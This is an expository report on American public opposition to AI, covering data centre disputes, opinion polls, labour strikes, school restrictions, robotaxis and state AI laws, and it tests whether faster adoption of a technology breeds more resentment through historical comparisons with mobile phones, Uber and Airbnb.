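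The evidence on electricity prices differs by region. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that prices had generally risen less in states where demand had grown most since 2019, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. But most of those years came before the AI building boom. Supply has since become tight in the PJM grid, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The cost of PJM's auctions, which pay power plants to be available at peak demand, rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later total to data centres, including some not yet built. Customers' complaints about prices are therefore well founded in PJM but may be much less so in regions with spare capacity.

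Developers reply that they will cover their own costs. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. Such promises depend on utility regulators, who decide how to divide the cost of new equipment that serves many customers.

Water use is a stronger objection to data centres locally than nationally. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It*, an opinion article, calls the concern "fake" because American data centres use about 0.04 per cent of the country's fresh water, or 6 per cent as much as golf. In a dry county, however, one large user can strain the local supply. The national figure also leaves out much of the water that data centres use indirectly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that the power stations supplying them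 used about twelve times as much water as the buildings themselves. Many newer data centres recycle their cooling water, as the one in Saline Township will, but this usually takes more electricity.

Noise affects far fewer people. Neighbours describe a constant hum from cooling equipment, with buzzing and rattling. Most noise limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a site can comply and still keep people awake. Distance and better equipment reduce the noise, so it is one of the easier complaints for a council to deal with before construction.

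Opponents are largely correct that data centres create few long-term jobs. Building one may employ about 500 people for two to six years, according to Gradient Flow, and many of those jobs are well paid and do not require a degree. Once open, a data centre needs far fewer workers than a car factory of similar size. City Journal, which favours building data centres, also describes the long-run effect on jobs as negligible.

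Tax revenue is the stronger argument for data centres. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, or roughly $700 for each of its 28,000 residents. But many states give data centres tax breaks. Texas's sales tax exemption is projected to cost about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock. A town can therefore gain revenue from a data centre while the rest of the state pays for the tax breaks.

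Local officials sometimes signed nondisclosure agreements that stopped them from naming the developer or saying how much electricity a project would need. Companies use these agreements routinely, but residents who learned the facts from rumours often concluded that the council and the company had been working in secret. After that, many did not believe promises about bills or water, even reasonable ones. Residents of Mount Pleasant had another reason for doubt, because the electronics company Foxconn had promised 13,000 jobs there in return for public support and created about 1,000.

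### Attempts to override local refusals

President Trump has been the most prominent defender of data centres. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. He condemned New York's pause and said that Hochul opposed data centres for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In August he wrote that communities that rejected data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". On 3 December 2026 he signed a law that simplifies federal permits for infrastructure. It should help developers build the power plants they need, but it does not let them build data centres on land that a county has refused to rezone.

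Congress could go further. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which limited local control over phone masts, as a precedent. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a narrower bill that would reduce federal regulation of data centres that generate their own power. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead called for a national moratorium.

State governments are unlikely to help developers overcome local opposition as they helped Uber. Many have overridden local limits on new housing, but governors who once welcomed data centres are now restricting them. One reason may be that AI companies lack Uber's ability to mobilise its users. A chatbot works just as well if a town refuses a data centre, so its users have no reason to attend the hearing. Developers have to rely on utilities, construction workers and their own lobbyists.

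Developers have had more success in the courts, as in Saline Township. Local officials and judges have also kept some questions off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled in March 2026 that the ordinance was not subject to a referendum.

### Neighbours and everyone else

Milltown Partners found that only 8 per cent of people who opposed a data centre near their home knew of one already there. Axios took this as a sign that data centres had become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre, and people fighting a proposal do not yet have one nearby. Pew Research Center made a more useful comparison in April 2026, between people who live near an existing or planned site and people who do not, and found that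 distance had little effect on opinion.

In a University of Michigan survey of local officials, 62 per cent of those in townships thought that most of their residents would strongly oppose a large data centre, compared with 35 per cent of those in cities, according to CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*. These are officials' impressions, but they fit the shift in construction towards rural areas, where a huge building is a bigger change. Pew found that 87 per cent of existing data centres are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

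Neighbours also started much of the campaigning. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre before most Americans had an opinion on the subject. Mahoney traces the national opposition largely to that dispute.

A survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 suggests that people judged data centres much as they judged factories and warehouses, by weighing the benefits against the burdens. Expected effects on quality of life mattered more than electricity prices, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. The public was still divided at that time, and opposition then grew quickly. Ordinary dislike of industrial buildings cannot easily explain this growth, since the buildings changed little in six months. News coverage, electricity bills and hostility to AI itself had all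 increased, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

Noise and the loss of farmland affect people within a few miles of a data centre, but higher prices in the PJM auction are passed on to households hundreds of miles away. Many opponents with no project near them are therefore still bystanders, because they may be paying for data centres elsewhere.

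## Public opinion of AI, and resistance at work, in schools and in law

Americans had become wary of AI by 2023, three years before opposition to data centres surged. Pew Research Center has asked six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives every result for adults as a whole, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives them by age.

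| Survey | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, 18–29 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% | 45% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% | 56% |
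| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2021 question used different wording, describing "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks. The change in wording cannot explain the rise, because the new wording produced nearly the same result in December 2022 as the old wording had in 2021.

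The overall figure has barely moved since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In 2026, for the first time, a majority of young adults were more concerned than excited about AI, although they use chatbots more than older people do. Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

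Other survey questions also drew more negative answers than positive ones. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent a positive one. For their own lives, 31 per cent expected a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported similar figures of 64 and 8 per cent from an AP-NORC poll in September, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying too quickly. Pew asked again in October, and Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, found that concern about speed had grown. More people also expected AI to harm the environment and school education, and young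 adults accounted for much of that increase.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. Many people choose a middle option when there is one, and 37 per cent chose "equally" in Pew's June survey. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. Support appears to range from a tenth to a third of the public depending on the question, but it was lower than opposition in all five surveys.

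### Experts and other countries

People who work on AI view it much more favourably than the public does. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Thirty-nine per cent of experts and 64 per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

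The experts know more about the technology, but they also have more to gain from it. About three-quarters thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, with most people in both groups worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

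Opinion is far more favourable in much of Asia. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83 per cent of respondents in China said products and services using AI made them excited, as did 76 per cent in Indonesia and 74 per cent in South Korea. In India 79 per cent were excited and 63 per cent nervous, so many were both. Ipsos polls online, and its respondents in countries such as China and India are more urban and better educated than the population, which probably raises the figures, but the gap with the United States is too large for sampling alone to explain.

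Enthusiasm for AI may have peaked. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reported that the share of people worldwide who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. A year later, people in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years were less likely to say so.

### Is this hostility unusual?

Krugman thinks so. In Pew's 1999 survey, 66 per cent of Americans had called cellular phones a change for the better, and the internet did slightly better still. Krugman adds that in 2015, when social media was fairly new, 71 per cent said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 per cent a negative one. He offers five reasons why AI has met a colder reception:

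- The companies themselves predicted terrible consequences, partly to impress investors. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent.
- Employers and software companies are imposing AI on people who did not ask for it.
- Data centres make its costs visible.
- The public had already lost trust in technology companies by 2022, because of social media and because familiar products had got worse.
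- People associate AI with a few very rich men and expect it to concentrate wealth further.

The polls are less comparable than the argument requires. In 1999, 16 years after mobile phones went on sale, Pew asked whether they had been a change for the better. Pew asks people how they feel about the increasing use of AI, or what they expect from it over the next 20 years. People tend to judge a device they already own more kindly than a change they can only imagine. Nobody seems to have asked Americans in 1986 what mobile phones would do to society by 2006. The 2015 figures are about companies, and a person can distrust Facebook but like the internet.

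Still, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, half the country tells pollsters it is more worried than excited about AI, which is a poor result for a consumer product. More people called nuclear energy a change for the better than for the worse, even though it was the worst-rated of the technologies mentioned from the 1999 survey.

People had already lost trust in technology companies by the end of 2022, when only 38 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, so distrust alone did not cause the later jump in concern. Amodei's forecast about jobs and most of the data centre disputes came after the jump. Company leaders had given earlier warnings, though, such as the one-sentence statement Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed in May 2023, which put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The simplest explanation for the jump is that ChatGPT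 showed millions of people what AI could do. Krugman's reasons better explain why concern has not subsided since, and why young people are now as concerned as their parents.

### What use shows

More than a billion people use AI, which is the best evidence against Krugman's view. If using a technology counts as a vote for it, as Guadamuz argued about data centres, AI has wide support. In the United States, 33 per cent of adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49 per cent in February 2026, about half of them every day. Users mostly think they benefit. Among all adults, including non-users, 30 per cent told Pew Research Center that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent that they hurt it.

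Some of that use is hardly a choice. Sixty per cent of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not users want them. Sara Watson, a technology analyst interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)*, thinks this lack of consent is central to the resistance. She says people who never agreed to use AI are finding it in every device and software update. People also use AI without fully trusting it. In China, 79 per cent told Ipsos that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, as did 52 per cent in Australia, the lowest share among the Asia-Pacific markets surveyed.

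A person can also benefit from AI and reasonably expect it to do harm. A graduate who uses a chatbot to write job applications is competing with other graduates who use one too, for jobs that employers may automate. If she alone stopped using it, she would be at a disadvantage. Phone users were in a similar position when they complained about other people's calls. High use therefore suggests that voters would resist losing their own chatbots, but it is weak evidence of whether they would oppose rules on the companies that make them.

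### Work: writers, actors and video games

Hollywood's writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, and its actors joined them on 14 July, the first time both had been on strike together since 1960. AI was one of several issues. Streaming had reduced residuals, the payments writers and actors receive when studios show their work again, and many writers were working fewer weeks a year. But the prospect of a studio feeding scripts into a chatbot, or scanning an extra once and reusing the image forever, made the dispute easy for outsiders to follow. In August, Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans sympathised more with the writers than with the studios.

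The Writers Guild settled its strike with the studios after 148 days. Under the contract, studios may use AI, but nothing it generates counts as a writer's work, so a studio cannot give a writer an AI draft and pay only the lower rewrite fee. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI, and cannot require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The two sides could not agree on whether studios may train AI on old scripts, so the Guild reserved the right to object.

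The actors' strike ended in November after 118 days. Producers must now give an actor a reasonably specific description of how a digital replica will be used, get the actor's consent before making or using it, and pay for it. If they want to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human, they must notify the union and bargain with it. About 78 per cent of the actors who voted approved the deal, compared with 99 per cent of the writers who voted on theirs, and some opponents thought its AI clauses were too weak.

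AI was a bigger issue in the next strike than in those. On 26 July 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, called its video game performers out on strike. The union and the game companies had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, and the union said it was striking over the remaining one, AI. It wanted performers whose movements the companies record to have the same protection as those whose voices or faces players recognise. The companies replied that their offer already required consent and fair pay. The strike lasted almost 11 months. The contract that members ratified in July 2025, with 95 per cent in favour, requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a future strike, so that companies cannot replace them with their replicas.

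In all three disputes the workers bargained over who controls AI and who gets paid, rather than trying to keep it out of the industry. Watson argues that the Luddites likewise objected to losing their jobs and social support, not to textile machines themselves. Bargaining of this kind suits people with a strong union and skills that an employer cannot quickly replace. Uber's drivers had neither, and their strikes raised fares and drew other drivers onto the road.

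### Schools: New York and Los Angeles

Both cities' school districts had tried to keep AI out before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its network in December 2022 and New York did so the next month, mainly because they feared cheating. New York reversed its decision in May 2023, when its chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the initial caution had overlooked the technology's potential. In 2024 Los Angeles launched its own chatbot, "Ed", to advise pupils and parents. It withdrew the service within months, after the start-up that built it collapsed.

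In September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, restricted AI again. New York banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Unlike the first restrictions, these came after teachers and parents had spent nearly four years seeing what pupils did with chatbots. Pew's October survey, which found growing worry about schools, took place a few weeks later.

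One well-known experiment supports some caution about AI in schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers instead of answers, improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm. These findings favour controlling how pupils use AI over banning it. New York's ban also does not cover the age group studied.

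Schools can keep phones out of lessons by having pupils lock them in pouches, but even if a school bans chatbots, a pupil can still ask one to write an essay at home.

### The street: robotaxis and violence

Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver, are the form of AI that people most often meet on the road. In San Francisco in July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel began immobilising robotaxis belonging to Waymo and its rival Cruise by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The group opposed cars in general as well as driverless ones. The fire department also complained, having recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. State regulators nevertheless voted 3 to 1 in August to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

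In October one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit after accusing the company of withholding video of the crash, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the business. The crash and Cruise's handling of it stopped the service, which the cone protests had not done. Waymo kept operating and expanded to other cities. Its researchers have reported about four-fifths fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads, so the safety objection is now much weaker against Waymo than it was against Cruise.

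It is unclear whether attacks on Waymo's driverless cars reflect opposition to AI. A crowd burned one in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, and protesters burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration raids. Some demonstrators objected that police could obtain the cars' camera footage, but empty cars that will not drive away are also easy to burn.

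Taxi drivers have a simpler motive, because robotaxis threaten their income. In 2024, Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, in central China, offered rides for as little as 4 yuan that might cost 18 yuan or more in an ordinary cab. Despite the national enthusiasm for AI that Ipsos measured, a local taxi company petitioned the authorities to limit the robotaxis.

In New York the incumbents have had more success. The state requires a human driver, and in January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing some commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. The city's transport workers' union and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had campaigned for the 2018 cap on ride-hailing cars, fought the plan. Hochul withdrew it in February for lack of support in the legislature. Uber drivers, who had taken business from yellow cabs, were now trying to protect their own from robotaxis. Uber was on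 the other side, offering Waymo rides through its app in cities such as Austin and Atlanta.

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Days later police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt in either attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack on Altman's home. Like Britain's mast fires in 2020, these crimes show that some supporters of a cause are dangerous, but not how many people sympathise.

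### State laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so several states have written their own rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

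A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law of July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

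These laws are only loosely connected with the public's anger. They deal mainly with disasters such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, and the campaign for them came largely from researchers and safety organisations. Anthropic, which the California law regulates, endorsed it. The laws would not reassure graduates worried about work or families worried about their electricity bills, but they do match some of the concerns people report in polls. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and 73 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll cited by Roser were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

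The AI industry's allies have tried to use federal law to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters said that a company could not comply with 50 different sets of rules and that the resulting delay would help China. Uber had similarly complained of having to obey a different ordinance in every city. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the clause, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through.

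An attempt to attach preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order called on Congress to set a national standard that would leave in place state laws on child safety and most local control over data centres. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the threat depends on the courts and on how much a state wants the money. In November 2026 New York was registering developers under the RAISE Act.

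Preemption is harder to win for AI than it was for ride-hailing. Uber's lobbyists could approach one state capital at a time and needed only a majority in each, whereas a federal law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Politicians also have little reason to fear that voters will punish them for opposing the AI industry. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party.

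## Did faster spread bring stronger opposition?

Americans are warier of AI than they were of mobile phones, and AI has spread much faster. Some people think the speed explains the wariness, because workers, families and legislatures can only adjust so quickly. They argue that a technology that spreads fast meets more resentment than one that spreads slowly, even if both eventually do the same harm.

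In a Lemelson-MIT survey, Americans chose the mobile phone as the invention they most hated but could not live without. Merton Flemings, who directed the survey, explained that people resent technologies they must adapt to quickly, according to Zorich's *The Technologies We Love to Hate*. By contrast, Flemings said, cars and television took decades to reach half the market.

The argument is easiest to follow for jobs. Suppose a city has 3,000 taxi drivers who each work for 30 years, so about 100 retire every year. If a new service takes away the work of 100 drivers a year and nobody new joins the trade, the trade can shrink without anyone losing a job. If the service takes away the work of 600 a year, 500 of them have to find other work, and some will still owe money on their cabs. Laws can also lag behind fast growth. New York's council took three years and two attempts to cap ride-hailing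 cars, while their number grew by more than half.

The survey gives Flemings little support. The alarm clock came second and television third, and neither was new in 2003. Television had also spread faster than he suggested, from about 9 per cent of American households in 1950 to about 65 per cent in 1955. Of the respondents, 95 per cent agreed that inventions in general had improved their lives.

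### How fast each technology spread

By August 2024, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, at work or elsewhere, according to a regular survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares this with the spread of personal computers and the internet, counting from the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and personal computers about 12. The economists later raised their estimate for 2024 to 45 per cent. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 62 per cent, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's public FRED database.

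AI could spread faster than older technologies because ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that people already owned. The first American mobile phone customers paid $3,000 for a handset and more than $100 a month for service, according to RCR Wireless. The industry's trade association, CTIA (2009), reported only 91,600 subscribers in January 1985.

| Technology | Launch | How far it had spread | An early major restriction | Strongest opposition |
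|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 1983 | 39 subscriptions per 100 Americans after 17 years; 62% of US adults owned one after 19 | New York State's ban on handheld phones at the wheel, after 18 years | Campaigns against masts, and arson in Britain in 2020 |
| Uber | 2010 | 15% of US adults had used a ride-hailing app after 5 years, and 36% after 8 | Germany's national injunction against UberPop, after 4 years | Strikes and attacks on cars in Paris |
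| Airbnb | 2008 | 11% of US adults had used a home-sharing site after 7 years | New York State's ban on short lets of whole flats, after 2 years | Barcelona's street protests and its plan to end all tourist-flat licences |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 45% of US adults under 65 used it after less than 2 years, and 62% after 3½ | Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT, after 4 months | Local votes and moratoria against data centres |

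The figures on spread measure different things. FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the United States* divides the number of phone contracts by the whole population. Some people had two contracts and most children had none, so this rate can be higher or lower than the share of adults with a phone. Subscriptions did not pass half the population until mid-2003, according to the trade magazine TWICE, but Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) shows that 62 per cent of adults already owned a mobile phone in October 2002.

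The Uber and Airbnb rows include anyone who had ever taken a ride or booked a room, even through a rival company. The figures come from Pew surveys in late 2015 and late 2018. Phone owners were paying a monthly bill, so 15 per cent of adults owning phones meant a bigger change in daily life than 15 per cent having tried ride-hailing.

Surveys of AI use also give different results. In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots at all. *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that Edison Research put weekly use of AI platforms at 52 per cent that same month and 65 per cent by May. Weekly users cannot outnumber people who ever use a product, so the two surveys must have reached different people or asked about different products. The gap between workers and companies is wider. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen,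 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, while about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year.

Many people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the job. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), also by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of work tasks for which more than half of the people doing them used AI was below 3 per cent. Most workers have therefore had less to adjust to than the 62 per cent figure suggests, though the change may feel sudden to computer programmers, about 80 per cent of whom use AI.

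Faster-spreading technologies seem to have met restrictions sooner. The table ranks them AI, Uber, Airbnb, mobile phones by speed of spread, and AI, Airbnb, Uber, mobile phones by how soon they were restricted. But two random orderings of four things will agree at least this closely one time in six. The second ordering also depends on which restrictions count as major. California regulators ordered Uber to stop within months of its launch, but it kept operating. Using New York's pause on large data centres instead of Italy's block on ChatGPT would raise AI's time to restriction from four months to more than three and a half years.

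Uber and Airbnb would probably have broken existing taxi and housing rules just as soon if they had grown half as fast.

The internet is the clearest exception. It reached 40 per cent of Americans in about five years, while mobile phones took 17 years to reach a similar level of subscriptions. Yet in Pew's 1999 survey, slightly more people called the internet a change for the better than said the same of mobile phones.

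### The same technology in different places

Comparing places that received the same technology removes many of these differences. Finland had 5 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 1990 and 72 in 2000, according to Statistics Finland (2008). The United States went from 2 to 39 over the same years. Yet Burgess found almost no worry in Finland about the health effects of phones, while American towns were fighting over masts throughout the decade. If faster spread caused more resentment, we would expect Finns to have been angrier than Americans.

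Britain fits the claim better. Between April 2000 and late 2001, the number of phones there rose from about 25 million to 42 million, or roughly 19 more per 100 people a year. Finland added just under 15 per 100 in its fastest year, 1998, and America added about 8 in its fastest year. Britain also had the most intense press coverage of the three. But the scare began in 1996, so this growth cannot have started it, though rapid growth in 1999 may have prolonged the coverage because it led to more masts.

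Uber's record in different countries is evidence against the claim. Germany stopped UberPop most completely, when Uber had been offering it there for about five months and had few customers. In the United States, where ride-hailing spread furthest, most states rewrote their laws to suit it. Thelen argues that each country's institutions brought different opponents into the dispute, and her explanation does not depend on how quickly Uber grew.

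New York City supports the claim better. The number of cars for hire outside the yellow cab fleet grew by about 6,000 a year between 2011 and 2015, when the first proposal for a cap failed. It then grew by more than 12,000 a year until 2018, when the cap passed. But the total number of cars was also much higher by 2018, and traffic depends on how many cars there are rather than how recently they arrived. The city's drivers had also had three more years to fall behind on their loans.

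In Pew Research Center's surveys, Americans aged 50 to 64 took up chatbots faster than those under 30 but became less worried about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if faster adoption led to more resentment. The share of the older group who had used chatbots rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while among people under 30 it rose from 55 to 66 per cent. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56 to 47 per cent in the older group and rose from 39 to 55 per cent among the young. Pew changed the wording of its question about chatbots in between, so the exact gains in use are uncertain. Young people's fears about jobs explain the difference better than the speed at which they took up chatbots.

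Among all adults, concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, when AI was new to most people, and has hardly changed since, although use has kept growing. These polls fit a version of the claim in which people react more to the sudden arrival of something powerful than to how fast it then spreads.

### How speed helps both sides

Rapid growth creates defenders as well as opponents. Uber could flood New York's council with emails in 2015 because thousands of New Yorkers already used the app. In Poland it gained millions of customers while the government argued about taxi law, and parliament then passed a weaker law than ministers had first proposed. If Uber had grown more slowly, it would have had fewer supporters when lawmakers voted.

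Fast spread also concentrates losses into a few years. A New York taxi medallion lost about four-fifths of its value in four years, and every owner could see why. If the price had fallen over 30 years, as owners retired, many would have blamed bad luck or the economy and had less reason to organise.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether a technology's users can vote in the place where it causes trouble. Uber gained allies as it grew in New York, where its passengers could vote, while Airbnb gained mostly opponents as it grew in Barcelona, where its guests could not.

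Opposition can also come long after a technology has stopped spreading. Smartphone ownership among American adults rose from 35 per cent in May 2011 to 67 per cent in April 2015, and had reached 90 per cent by September 2023. Most national school phone bans have come since then. Parents and teachers were reacting to years of experience with phones that nearly everyone owned, rather than to a sudden change.

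### When opposition sets the speed

A technology may also spread slowly because people oppose it, which statisticians call reverse causation. Uber grew slowly in Germany because taxi firms got a court to stop it. Anyone who compares countries will then find strong opposition alongside slow growth, and may wrongly conclude that fast growth never causes resentment.

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2006), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tested whether opponents slow the spread of technologies. They used data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They could not measure lobbying directly, so they identified where they expected it to succeed and checked whether technologies spread more slowly there.

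In their model, the makers of an old technology offer legislators a payment, *C*, to regulate a new one heavily. Legislators accept if

*C* ≥ 2*b*(1 − β) + *S*.

Here *S* is the cost of getting the regulation past courts and other checks, and *b* is what a period in office is worth to the legislators. β is 1 where legislators can pass a harmful regulation without risking their jobs, and lower where voters may vote them out for it. The 2 reflects the two future periods in office they stand to lose. The old producers will pay no more than the profit they would make from the delay, so they have little reason to lobby if the new technology is so much better that it will win anyway, or if competition among many small producers leaves each with little profit.

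If the owners of older technologies obstruct new ones, weak courts and unaccountable governments should hold back a new technology more when it has a close older rival. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern for every political institution they examined. Bad government might slow the adoption of all technologies for many reasons, but it is hard to see why it would especially delay those with an older rival unless the rival's owners were getting in the way. Their historical examples include the railways in nineteenth-century China. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2005), describes how the scribes' guild in fifteenth-century Paris delayed the city's first printing presses by 20 years.

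The study helps explain why mobile phones met so little resistance from incumbents. Fixed-line telephone companies had the most to lose, but many of them ran mobile networks themselves. Taxi and hotel owners had no such stake in Uber or Airbnb. The German injunction does not fit the model well, because Comin and Hobijn treat effective courts as a protection against lobbyists who want new barriers, whereas German taxi firms used an effective court to enforce an existing barrier. The model also leaves out the neighbours of phone masts, who opposed them without having profits to protect.

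Factors other than opposition also affect how fast a technology spreads. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and linked them closely to how companies manage staff and whether they encourage AI use. An employer who pushes AI on reluctant staff may raise both its use and their resentment, so use and resentment can rise together without one causing the other.

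### Learning about harms in time

Even if speed does not make people angrier, it may leave governments less able to respond to their complaints. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

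Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a political version of the dilemma. As an industry grows, it gains voters among its workers and customers, money for campaigns and a story to tell the public. Regulators usually learn about harms only as the industry grows, so they have to learn enough before it becomes too powerful to regulate. Callander suggests having an independent agency regulate the industry from early on, since elected politicians are easier to pressure, or keeping the richest companies separate from those that employ the most people and have the most public sympathy.

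Uber's history in Poland follows this pattern closely, but New York's treatment of Airbnb does not. The city removed most short-term lets 15 years after Airbnb's website opened, and capped the number of ride-hailing cars eight years after Uber's launch. In both cases it could still impose controls late, though they harmed hosts and new drivers.

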